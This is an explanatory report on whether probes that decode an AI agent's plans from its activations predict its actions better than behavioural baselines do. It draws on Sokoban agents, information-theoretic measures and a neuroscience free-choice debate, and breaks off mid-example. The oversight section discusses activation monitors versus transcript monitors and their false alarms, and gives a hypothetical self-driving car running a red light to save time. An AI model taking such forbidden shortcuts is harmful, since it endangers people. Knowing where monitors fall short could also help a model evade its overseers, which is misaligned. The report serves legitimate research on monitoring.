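# Do decoded plans predict an AI agent's actions better than its observable behaviour does?

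## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that acts in steps: it receives information about its surroundings, picks an action, and receives new information once the action has taken effect. Many agents run on neural networks. A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output, and whoever runs the network can record them. Researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict from the activations at one moment what the agent will do some steps later. Accurate predictions may suggest that the probe has decoded the agent's plan. Showing that decoded plans are a good way to foresee the agent's actions also requires comparing the probe's predictions with those an observer could make without the activations.

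In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each stands on a marked target square. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels in which three of the four boxes start right next to targets, while the fourth can reach its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, their agent takes the short route. Four steps into such a level, a probe on the agent's activations correctly predicts that its remaining pushes will follow this route. But anyone who glanced at the board, knowing only that the agent is decent at Sokoban, would have predicted the same. This case therefore doesn't show whether the probe improves on that guess.

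The decoded plan may have quite a lot of influence on the agent's actions. The researchers could make the agent take a longer route by editing its activations, which is evidence about what steers it. But the edits don't test whether the probe predicted the agent's actions better than its observable behaviour did.

### Sokoban and the network that plays it

Bush and colleagues use a version of Sokoban with four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 grid of walls and floor. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, but if a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. An episode, meaning one attempt at one level, ends when all four boxes are on targets or after roughly 115 to 120 steps. The agent earns 10 points for finishing and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses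 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use nearly the same game, but with a step penalty of 0.1 and a border of wall squares that brings the grid to 10×10.

Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can lose the level long before time runs out. The right first push often depends on pushes that come much later, which makes the game a popular test of planning. Two other properties matter a great deal for forecasting. The agent sees the whole board, and each move from a given position has exactly one possible result.

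The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). A ConvLSTM is a network layer whose memory is a grid, with each position updated from its own neighbourhood. A DRC(D, N) stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times before every move. Each run is called a tick. Most of the Sokoban research concerns DRC(3,3), which has three layers and three ticks, so each move takes nine layers of computation in sequence. An encoder turns the board into a grid of numbers that goes into every layer. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer on the next tick, and a final block turns the result into a score for each action. The memory carries over from one move to the next. In the agent of Bush and colleagues, each layer's main memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, so researchers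 can examine the memory for a single square.

This network learned from reward alone, which is what "model-free" means in the two titles. It has no explicit model of Sokoban's rules and no built-in search routine like a chess program's. After 250 million training steps, Bush and colleagues' agent solved 97.3% of new levels of the standard difficulty. If the agent plans, it learned to do so during training, and its plans are encoded in its activations in a form that no one designed, which is why researchers use probes to look for them.

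### Observation, policy, probe, plan

An observation is what the agent receives at one step. A Sokoban agent receives the board, with each square coded as something such as a wall, empty floor, a box or a box on a target. A language-model agent receives the text so far. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Guez and colleagues write it as a map from the whole history of observations to a probability for each action. After training, experimenters often have the agent take the most probable action, so the same history always leads to the same action.

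A probe is kept simple on purpose, because a large one could solve part of the puzzle by itself. It is usually linear, meaning that it scores each possible label by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the products. The researcher fits the weights on recorded episodes, where the outcome is already known, and tests them on new ones. The smallest probes of Bush and colleagues use the 32 numbers at a single square and have 160 weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes the worry that a probe's score may reveal more about the probe than about the network under study.

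Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Bush and colleagues require more of a planning agent, which must form such sequences, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. The first definition is enough for forecasting. A decoded plan is the set of future actions, or effects of actions, that a probe reads from the agent's activations. In Sokoban, the probe might choose one of five labels for each square: the next box to leave the square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will ever leave it again. The trail of arrows in the opening example shows these labels drawn on the board.

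### Baselines, from weakest to strongest

A behavioural baseline is any forecast of the agent's actions that does not use its activations. The choice of baseline matters because the network computes its activations from its observations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states as a proposition that if this computation involves no randomness, the activations hold no information about future behaviour that the complete input lacks. A forecaster with that input and unlimited computing power would therefore predict at least as well as any probe. Real forecasters are limited, so activations can still help them by supplying results the network has already computed.

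| Baseline | What it works from | What a probe shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing | The activations carry some signal, perhaps only how common each label is |
| Label frequency | How often each action or label occurs | The forecast tracks the situation |
| Linear model on the observation | The current board or text, weighted and summed | The answer does not lie in plain form in the input |
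| Trained network on the observation | The same input, with a model able to combine its parts | A capable learner with the same data did not work the answer out from the current situation |
| Trained network with history | Past observations and actions as well | The gain does not come merely from the agent's memory of earlier steps |
| Simulated run | The agent's policy, playing forward in a model of its environment | Reading the plan beats letting a copy of the agent play ahead |

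In Sokoban, no box ever leaves most squares, so a forecaster that always predicts the most common label, "never", will be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore score their probes by macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common labels equal weight.

They compare against linear probes on the raw board. That is a reasonable way to test whether the network represents the labels or the probe works them out, but these probes are weak as rival forecasters. The one-square version receives only whether its square holds a wall, a box or the agent, so no amount of training could let it predict where a box is heading.

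A network trained to predict actions from the observation is a much stronger baseline. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used one with image-processing layers and a Transformer, which received the current board and the current action. Belinkov lists dedicated models of this sort among the upper bounds for a probe, since they indicate how well the task can be done. Here, such a model is the baseline that decoded plans have to beat. If the agent has a memory, as a DRC does, giving the baseline the agent's history as well makes the comparison fairer still. The current board determines which solutions remain possible, but the last ten moves may show which one the agent has been pursuing.

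The simulated run has an odd status. Chung and colleagues point out that with a perfect model of the environment one could compute the distribution of future actions exactly, with no predictor at all. Sokoban's rules fit in a paragraph, so a perfect model costs next to nothing. If the copy starts with the same memory and always takes its most probable action, its run will match the real one move for move. No probe can beat that, and in Sokoban a plan reader could at best be quicker or cheaper. Chung and colleagues set the perfect case aside as impractical for most settings and used a learned, fallible model instead. For a car that steers by camera there may be no usable simulator, and a bad one could forecast worse than a trained network, which would swap the last places in the table. (The copy does compute activations as it runs. The forecaster only watches its moves.)

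### Decodable, better, causal

The literature uses phrases like "the agent represents its plan" for findings of different strength, so this report uses three separate terms. Decodability means a probe predicts future actions better than chance or guessing from label frequencies. Predictive advantage means a forecast that uses the agent's activations beats a behavioural baseline on the same test cases, and the claim is meaningless unless the baseline is named. Causal effect is the change in the agent's actions when researchers edit the activations that carry the decoded plan.

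Decodability can hold where the other two fail. Suppose a researcher gives a second DRC random weights, never trains it, and feeds it the boards that the real agent sees. A probe on its activations could still forecast some of the agent's moves, even though this network has no influence on them. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from randomised networks, since random processing scrambles the input without erasing it. A well-trained network given the board should predict the moves at least as well, so the probe would have no predictive advantage. Editing the untrained network would also change nothing about what the agent does. The same probe might well beat a *linear* model on the raw board, because random mixing can let a linear probe use combinations of squares, so beating that baseline is weak evidence of a plan.

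Something similar can happen inside the agent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a network may carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Taufeeque and colleagues found a mild case of this: one of their probes forecasts the agent's own movements fairly well, but edits based on it seldom change them. Leftover information that forecasts well is enough for an overseer who only wants a warning, but not for one who hopes to prevent the action by rewriting the plan.

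In the opening example, by contrast, the plan was decodable and had a causal effect, but whether it also gave a predictive advantage remained open.

### Horizon and test positions

The horizon is how many steps before an action the forecast is made. Chung and colleagues asked for the next five actions and gave credit only when all five were right. They also asked whether the agent would stand on a given square at any time within five steps, which is a looser test. One step ahead, the move is often obvious from the board. Further ahead, there are more possibilities, and a forecaster without access to the plan has more chances to go wrong, so one would expect a plan reader to have the advantage at long horizons.

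Both forecasts have to be made from the same moment in the episode. Gao makes this a condition of any claim that activations add predictive value, and it is easy to break by accident, for example when the probe works from a later point than the baseline does. Sokoban's arrows also have no fixed horizon. An arrow gives the direction in which a box will next leave a square, which could happen in two moves or in fifty, and the arrows together don't show which route the agent will take first. When Bush and colleagues instead trained probes to predict the action exactly *n* steps ahead, the probes did only slightly better than the same kind of probe on the raw board.

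On many boards the decoded plan and the obvious guess agree, as they do in the opening example, and adding more such boards to a test doesn't help separate the two forecasts. A counterfactual test position is one built or selected so that a forecast from the plan differs from a forecast from the observation. In one level from Bush and colleagues, the shortest route for a box at the upper left seems to be down through a corridor to a central target. But the box would plug the corridor and cut the agent off from the side it needs to push from. The plan decoded by the probe takes the short route at the first tick and, a few ticks later, a longer one that works. A forecast based on distance has the box going through the corridor, while one based on the revised plan has it taking the longer route, so the agent's pushes show which forecast is right.

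Whether a position qualifies depends on the baseline, since a stronger forecaster would also spot the trap. The agent's errors are useful too, because a forecaster that assumes sensible play will fail to predict them. Bush and colleagues also built 200 levels in which pushing a box onto the nearest target permanently blocks a corridor. Without extra time to compute, their agent solves none of them. A good decoded plan should show the mistake before the agent makes it.

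### Why the comparison matters for oversight

Chung and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is going to run a red light to save time. A forecast a few seconds ahead would let someone intervene. People hope to do the same with language-model agents that send emails, run code or move money, by reading an agent's plan and stopping a harmful action before it happens.

A plan reader needs access to the model's activations, recorded behaviour to train on, fresh checks whenever the developer updates the model, and people to handle its false alarms. False alarms add up faster than the per-check error rate suggests. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate at each check will flag about 40% of harmless tasks if each task involves ten independent checks. As a source of warnings, a plan reader is worth using only if it raises correct alarms that a monitor reading only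 the transcript would miss or raise later.

The one other justification for plan reading is that it can save computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes can perform about as well as medium-sized language models that read the conversation, while using a small fraction of the computation, which makes them a sensible first filter. This is a good reason to use a probe, but it is a weaker claim than the one that attracts people to plan reading, and the paper leaves open whether any dangerous states are visible only in the activations. Results from October 2026 make the stronger claim look doubtful for language models, at least as a general rule. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) found a consistent but small gain from access to the original activations. In *The Agent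 Knew* (2026), which tested forecasts of unauthorised actions, monitors that read the text often matched or beat those that read the internal state.

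## How to measure what activations add

A trained Sokoban network is deterministic, so by Gao's proposition its activations contain no information about the agent's future moves that isn't already in the full sequence of boards. Yet a probe on the activations can predict those moves better than a model given the boards. The explanation for this apparent contradiction determines how to measure the probe's gain.

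### Why processing cannot add information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely moves has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four has 2. If Y is the agent's future action and X is what a forecaster observes, the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before the forecaster has seen anything. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after an ideal forecaster has seen X. The difference, H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the mutual information of X and Y.

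Let X be everything the network received and R the activations it computed from X. R has at most as much mutual information with Y as X has, because anyone with X could in principle compute R. This is a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality, and Gao's proposition is a case of it.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues therefore doubted whether probing makes sense at all, and called for a more formal definition of how easily information can be extracted.

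### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had given such a definition a few months earlier. It starts with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, so by the classical measure they already reveal the opponent's plans, but a reader without the key learns practically nothing from them. Decrypting the messages makes their information usable without adding any in the classical sense.

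Their definition begins by fixing a set of predictors, V, such as all linear models. Each predictor assigns a probability to every possible outcome and pays −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/8 costs 3 bits, and a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average cost that any member of V can achieve:

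H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ p(y|x), over all predictors p in V

The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in cost from having X as opposed to no input:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, these quantities equal the classical ones, and processing cannot increase them. If V is smaller, processing can increase the usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, points out that this doesn't violate the inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from their rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so the classical measures imply that the program learned almost nothing, although it plays better than any human.

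For example, suppose a Sokoban agent goes right when exactly one of two corridors is blocked and left when both or neither are, and that all four situations are equally common. A linear model of the board adds a weight for each blocked corridor. No choice of weights separates the two moves, so its best forecast gives each a probability of 1/2, for a log loss of 1 bit. If the agent's network computes "exactly one corridor is blocked" and stores the result in one activation, a linear probe on that activation can predict every move with zero loss. Usable information therefore rises from 0 bits to 1. But a small network with one hidden layer could learn the same rule from the board, and the probe would gain nothing over that baseline.

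In this case, the activation describes the corridors, not a plan, and the probe supplies the step from the corridors to the move. An agent with a different goal might compute the same description and then act differently. So a gain over a limited baseline shows that the network has done some processing that is useful for the forecast, but that processing need not be planning. Chung and colleagues found moderate gains with a DRC and with IMPALA, an agent they class as non-planning. They leave open whether the activations store plans or are just easier to learn from than raw boards. Similarly, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* that beating their text-only predictors doesn't establish that the text lacks the information.

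Training a second agent on the same boards with a different reward could help narrow down where the gain comes from. If the second agent's activations predicted the first agent's moves as well as the first agent's own activations do, the gain would come from general processing of the board. If they predicted those moves less well, the difference would relate to what the first agent is trying to achieve, though that could still be its preferences rather than a planned sequence of moves.

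### Probe capacity and control tasks

Concern about how much the probe itself contributes goes back at least to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

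A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on part-of-speech tagging and 92.8% on a control task with random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The larger probe could memorise most of the random labels, so its high score on part-of-speech tagging was weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Researchers still use the method and have adapted it to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from the reasoning a language model writes before answering, to predict whether patching a state into the model will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. Step number could be a similar shortcut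 for a Sokoban agent, because the agent behaves differently early in a level than near the end.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind control tasks. They argue that estimating how much information the activations hold requires the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one would underestimate that information. I think this disagreement doesn't matter for forecasting. A simple probe suits someone studying what form the information takes, but an observer predicting the agent's next action has no reason to use a weak forecaster.

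A fair comparison of forecasts uses the same type of model, the same training episodes and the same tuning effort for the activations and the board. If a deep network is trained on the activations and a linear model on the board, the result may reflect the difference between the predictors. Once the predictors match, it makes sense to increase the capacity of both, because any gain from activations that comes from simple processing of the board should shrink as the board-based predictor becomes able to do that processing itself.

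### The current board is not the whole input

The data-processing inequality applies to everything the network received, which for an agent with memory is more than the current observation. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write the memory at each step as a function of the previous memory, the last action and the new observation. The memory is therefore a function of the whole history of the episode up to that step. This means activations can hold information that even a forecaster with unlimited computing power could not get from the current observation.

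One of their test environments is the T-maze. In the usual version, the agent sees at the start which side the goal is on, walks down a corridor, and has to turn left or right at the end. The junction looks the same in both cases. If the goal is equally often on either side, a predictor given only the view of the junction has 1 bit of uncertainty about the turn, while a probe on a well-trained agent's memory may have none. A predictor given the whole history also has none, because the history shows which side the goal is on, so the probe's advantage over the junction-only predictor comes from the agent's memory of that earlier observation.

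Lambrechts and colleagues also found that, as their agents learned, the memory held more and more information about the agent's "belief", meaning the probability of each possible state given the history, for the parts of the environment that mattered to the task. A probe that predicts better than the current observation may therefore be decoding where the agent is likely to be or what lies out of sight, without decoding any plan.

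The history can matter in Sokoban even though the whole board is visible. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their DRC sometimes "paces", walking in a loop without touching a box. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on levels of medium difficulty. The board is the same at the end of a loop as at the start, but the DRC's memory has changed. During these loops the decoded plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at matched steps outside them.

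When the agent leaves the loop, it acts differently than it did the first time it faced that board. A predictor given only the current board makes the same forecast both times, so it can't be right about both. If it also had the history, it could learn that an agent that has just walked in a circle is likely to start pushing. Testing whether the plan adds anything to the history requires a baseline that has every board and move since the level began.

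For a language-model agent, the equivalent is all the text that went into the model, including any instructions its users don't see. If the baseline lacks those instructions, the probe may predict better simply because the activations reflect them. Such a probe could be useful to an overseer who can't otherwise access the instructions, but its advantage isn't evidence that plans are easier to read from activations than from text.

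### Two ways to subtract a baseline

Let B be the baseline input, for instance the history of boards and moves, and R the activations. The obvious measure is to train one predictor on each and subtract:

baselined probing = H(Y|B) − H(Y|R)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the second predictor both inputs:

conditional probing = H(Y|B) − H(Y|B,R)

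All of these are usable entropies, meaning they are relative to the chosen set of predictors, V. The formulas omit the V for brevity. In practice, each entropy is the average log loss, in bits, on new test cases.

Suppose a predictor given the baseline B has 0.80 bits of uncertainty left about the agent's next move, one given the activations R has 0.90, and one given both has 0.60. Baselined probing gives 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 bits, which suggests that adding the activations to the baseline would make predictions worse. Conditional probing gives 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20 bits.

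The two results differ because each input contains something that the other lacks. Adding R to B removes 0.20 bits, while adding B to R removes 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 bits. Baselined probing gives the difference, 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so any information in B that the activations have lost lowers the score. In Sokoban, the activations might indicate which box the agent intends to push next but no longer give the exact position of every wall. An observer can already see the walls and needs the activations only to learn which box comes next.

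The right measure depends on what the forecaster will have. An overseer can nearly always keep the transcript when adding a probe, so conditional probing matches the practical decision. Baselined probing is the right measure if the probe is meant to replace the other monitor, perhaps to save money.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both measures to ELMo, using the model's fixed vector for each word as the baseline. For coarse parts of speech, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits for the first layer above the word vectors and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the gap between the layers under baselined probing arose because the second layer had lost information about the word itself, which the baseline can supply in conditional probing.

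With ideal training, extra input can't make predictions worse, because the predictor can ignore it. In practice, predictors can overfit thousands of additional numbers, so a conditional gain may be slightly negative. A small gain is convincing only if it appears on new episodes and across repeated training runs.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A gain of 0.20 is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, addresses this by placing each probe score between two reference points. The scores are shares of explained variance: 1 for a perfect forecast, and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. With X again standing for the full input and B for a restricted part of it:

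floor = 1 − E[Var(Y|B)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y)

Here Var(Y) is the variance of the target, and E[Var(Y|B)] is the average variance that remains for an ideal forecaster who knows B. The floor is therefore the best score possible from the restricted input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from all of it. Headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. The normalised conditional score is the share of the headroom that the activations recover when added to B:

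normalised conditional score = (score with B and R − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.40, the ceiling is 0.80 and the combined score is 0.60, the gain is 0.20 and the headroom is 0.40, so the activations recover half of the headroom. If the ceiling were 0.65, the headroom would be 0.25 and the same gain would be 80% of it.

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which means combining the results of several studies into one estimate. The simulated studies disagree partly because of sampling noise, whose size each study reports, and partly because of real variation between the studies, which the network has to infer from how widely their results are scattered. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight that the studies should receive, which depends on both the noise and the real variation. The restricted input contained only the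 reported noise levels.

Garg then switched to data in which sampling noise dominated. The networks' prediction errors became 12 to 15 times larger for all but the smallest model, and in the largest model the probe's raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. For that model, linear predictors gave these results, averaged over five training runs:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
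| Ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Normalised conditional score | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The conditional gain nearly halved, but so did the headroom, because the shifted data contained less information about the target. The activations still captured about the same share of that information, so the smaller gain does not by itself show that the network's internal representation had deteriorated.

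The 0.95 is less reliable than the finding that it stayed the same. Because the data were simulated, Garg could also calculate that the true ceiling for the original data was 0.82, not 0.63. Against that ceiling, the activations alone recovered 78% of the headroom. Estimating a ceiling with weak predictors makes it too low, so the activations look better than they are.

This matters when comparing horizons. If a language model picks its words partly at random, nobody can predict the later random choices, so the ceiling is lower for forecasts further ahead. A shrinking gain may therefore reflect this randomness rather than a fading plan. Just before an action, the floor may be so close to the ceiling that even a perfect plan reader could add very little.

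Garg also calculated floors for several published probes, including some on a network trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which a newly placed disc flips the opposing discs it traps. A predictor based on who had placed each disc, without accounting for flips, could tell whether a square was black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. A linear probe on the activations reached only 74%. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the linear probe reached 99%, against a floor of 81%. The activations clearly contained the effect of the flips, but a linear probe could read it only in terms of whose turn it was. Without the floor, 74% would have looked like decent evidence that a linear probe could also read it in terms of black and white.

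When this scale is applied to an agent's plans and the baseline already receives the complete history, B and X are the same. By the data-processing inequality, activations then cannot improve an ideal forecaster's score, so the floor equals the ceiling. The scale becomes useful once the floor is the score of the best predictor that someone can actually train on the history. In Sokoban, the ceiling is 100% accuracy, because an exact simulation of an agent that always takes its most probable action predicts every move. If a history-based network predicted 70% of moves and adding the activations raised this to 85%, the activations would have recovered half of what that network missed.

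## Brain scans against the record of past choices

Between 2008 and 2014, neuroscientists debated a small version of this comparison, with people in place of AI agents and brain scans in place of activations. The behavioural record was a series of simple choices, and the competing forecast used only the person's last choice.

### Forecasting a button press from a scan

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), people lay in a scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose between a left and a right button and pressed it at once. They remembered which letter was on the screen when they made up their minds, so the researchers could estimate when they consciously decided. The presses came about 22 seconds into each trial on average. In 88.6% of cases, people reported deciding within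 the second before the press.

The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which picks up changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. Every two seconds it produced an image made up of 3 mm cubes. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell which button the person pressed from the pattern of activity in a small ball of neighbouring cubes. They repeated this for balls throughout the scanned part of the brain, and for time points from 10 seconds before the press to 16 seconds after. Each person completed ten five-minute runs, and the researchers trained the classifier on nine of them and tested it on the tenth.

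Activity in the frontopolar cortex, just behind the forehead, and in an area around the precuneus, towards the back of the brain, predicted the choice with about 60% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The predictive signal appeared 7 seconds before the conscious decision. Because changes in blood oxygen lag behind neural activity, the activity itself may have occurred up to 10 seconds before the decision.

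Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner aimed only at the frontopolar cortex. Their predictions were 57% accurate just before the decision and first beat chance about 7.5 seconds before it. In a third experiment, people chose between adding and subtracting two numbers. Soon's 2017 dissertation on all three experiments, *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, reports an accuracy of about 60% and a lead of about 4 seconds for this choice. Using electrical recordings, Jeay Bizot (2023) found that a classifier could not predict what people would spontaneously choose to do until very close to the movement. This casts some doubt on the long lead time but doesn't refute the earlier results, because electrical recordings can miss fine spatial patterns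 that fMRI detects.

Also, the 60% is the classifier's accuracy on patterns estimated from several presses, not on single presses. For each run, the researchers estimated one typical pattern for the left presses and one for the right, each from about five presses, and the classifier labelled those. They could compute these patterns only because they already knew which presses were left and which were right. Someone forecasting the next press would have only a single noisy pattern, and would probably do worse.

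### A forecast from the last choice

The choice could be decoded from the scans with better-than-chance accuracy, but chance is a fair baseline only if people choose at random. People asked to be spontaneous or random switch between two options more often than they would by chance.

Suppose someone switches buttons 60% of the time:

L R L L R R L R R L L

Of the ten presses after the first, five are left and five are right. Always guessing "left" gets five correct. Always guessing the opposite of the previous press gets six, because this person switched six times and repeated four. Over a long series, this rule will keep scoring 60% without any brain data, so 50% isn't the right baseline even though the person uses both buttons equally often.

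Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, tested the idea by repeating the button task without a scanner. Twenty students in Glasgow made 32 choices each. The researchers then trained the same kind of linear classifier as the brain studies used, but gave it only the previous response. For the 12 students who used the two buttons evenly enough to pass the 2008 experiment's selection rule, it was right 61.6% of the time. In a second study, which used adding and subtracting instead of buttons, it was right 64.1% of the time.

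The button result depends on which students are included. With 19 of the 20 included, accuracy fell to 55.4%, which did not differ significantly from chance. Selecting students with nearly equal totals for the two buttons may explain some of the gap. People who keep switching end up with such totals, so the selection could favour them. If so, the brain studies had the same problem. For the 2008 experiment, Soon and colleagues screened 36 people and scanned 14, chosen partly because they pressed both buttons about equally often. They then excluded two of the 14 from the analysis, one for pressing the right button too often.

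*Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) added an example of a sequence of ten choices in which each choice predicts the next with 65% accuracy. This example proves very little, because the rule is fitted to the same ten choices on which it is scored. The same method would score about 67% on a fair coin, averaged over all possible sequences of ten tosses. The 2012 classifiers were scored on choices held out of training, so they don't have this flaw.

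The Glasgow students, however, were not the people in the scanner. In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (2013), Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, from the group that ran the brain studies, published the choices of the people whose scans they had analysed. They predicted each choice by picking whatever had most often followed the previous one, learning this from all runs but one and testing it on the run left out. Accuracy averaged 64% for the buttons and 62% for the arithmetic. Individual scores for the buttons ranged from 36% to 75%, so the rule was useless for some people and quite good for others.

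| Choice | Forecast from | People | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | Brain patterns | 12 | about 60% | Soon and colleagues, 2008 |
| Buttons | Brain patterns | 11 | 57% | Bode and colleagues |
| Arithmetic | Brain patterns | 17 | about 60% | Soon |
| Buttons | Previous choice | 12, selected for balance | 61.6% | Lages and Jaworska |
| Buttons | Previous choice | 19 | 55.4% | Lages and Jaworska |
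| Arithmetic | Previous choice | 11 | 64.1% | Lages and Jaworska |
| Buttons | Previous choice | The same 12 as in the 2008 brain analysis | 64% | Allefeld and colleagues |
| Arithmetic | Previous choice | The same 17 as in the brain analysis | 62% | Allefeld and colleagues |

The table shows that 50% was too low a baseline. Allefeld and colleagues warn against also concluding that past choices predict a few points better than brain scans, because the history scores count single choices and the brain scores count patterns estimated over a whole run.

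The brain researchers had considered this from the start. They had checked how often people made one, two, three or more identical choices in a row, and the counts were roughly what coin tosses would produce. In the later analysis, the remaining uncertainty was 0.940 bits per choice for the buttons and 0.965 for the arithmetic, compared with 1 for a fair coin. But the person in the example, who switches 60% of the time, has 0.97 bits of uncertainty per choice, which is even closer to random, and always guessing a switch predicts 60% of their choices. The accuracy to be explained is also only 60%, so a nearly random sequence could still be predictable enough to account for it.

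### Does the scan show the last choice or the next one?

The second part of the objection is that if the last choice predicts the next, any trace of the last choice in the brain will too, and a classifier will use that trace. It might be leftover blood signal from the previous press, or people might recall their last choice just before making a new one.

Lages and Jaworska conceded that the timing seemed to count against a simple left-over signal. Decoding accuracy in the frontopolar cortex started at chance, rose as the decision approached and then dropped back, whereas a left-over signal should be strongest early on and then fade. Recall is harder to dismiss because a memory can disappear and come back, so Lages and colleagues argued that past choices could still have an influence even if accuracy returns to chance between choices.

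In their 2014 reply, *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, Soon, Allefeld and colleagues first pointed out that such a trace would have to be decoded very accurately. For the person who switches 60% of the time, a classifier that reads the last press perfectly from the brain and predicts the opposite is right 60% of the time. If it reads the last press with 80% accuracy, its forecast is right in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of cases. To reach 60% from the trace alone, it would have to read the last press correctly every time.

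The real participants switched buttons more often than that, 64.7% of the time, which lowers the required accuracy to about 84%. That is still higher than the accuracy Soon reports for the motor cortex after the decision, which stayed below 80% even though left and right presses produce plainly different activity there. These calculations treat each press separately, so they are only a rough guide to a classifier that works on whole runs.

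The reply then tested whether the brain patterns were traces of the previous choice. The researchers used the same scans and method but labelled each pattern "left" or "right" according to the *previous* choice. If the patterns were traces of that choice, accuracy should have risen, but no region predicted the previous choice significantly better than chance. When the researchers pooled three regions for the button task and two for the arithmetic task, accuracy was significantly higher for the upcoming choice than for the previous one (p < 0.05).

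This is good evidence against a plain trace, whether left over or recalled. But the comparison somewhat favours the upcoming choice, because the researchers ran it in the regions that had significantly predicted upcoming choices in the original analysis, which searched a very large number of positions. Some of the fit in those regions will be luck, and that luck helps only the labels used to pick them. Choosing the regions on one part of the data and comparing the labels on another would have removed the problem.

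The test also covers only the previous choice. Allefeld and colleagues found that a model using the last two choices best described most people, who tended to avoid long runs of the same choice. A brain pattern could reflect a leaning built up over several earlier choices, and so help predict the next one while revealing little about the last. According to the reply, earlier choices must shape later ones somehow. Its only objection is to the claim that the signal directly copies the previous choice.

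### History alone against history and brain together

Even if the patterns contain no trace of the last choice, they might not predict the next one better than a forecast based on the last choice. The label test examines only where the signal comes from. Testing whether the scan has a predictive advantage requires comparing a forecaster given the history with one given both the history and the scan, as in conditional probing. Neither side reported that comparison in this exchange.

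Comparing accuracies would not have been enough anyway. Suppose the last choice points to the right answer 60% of the time, and the scan gives a yes-or-no hint that is also right 60% of the time. If the hint is just a copy of the history, adding it changes nothing. Now suppose instead that the two make their mistakes independently:

- They agree in 52% of cases, and are then right about 69% of the time.
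- They disagree in the other 48%, and the forecaster can only guess.

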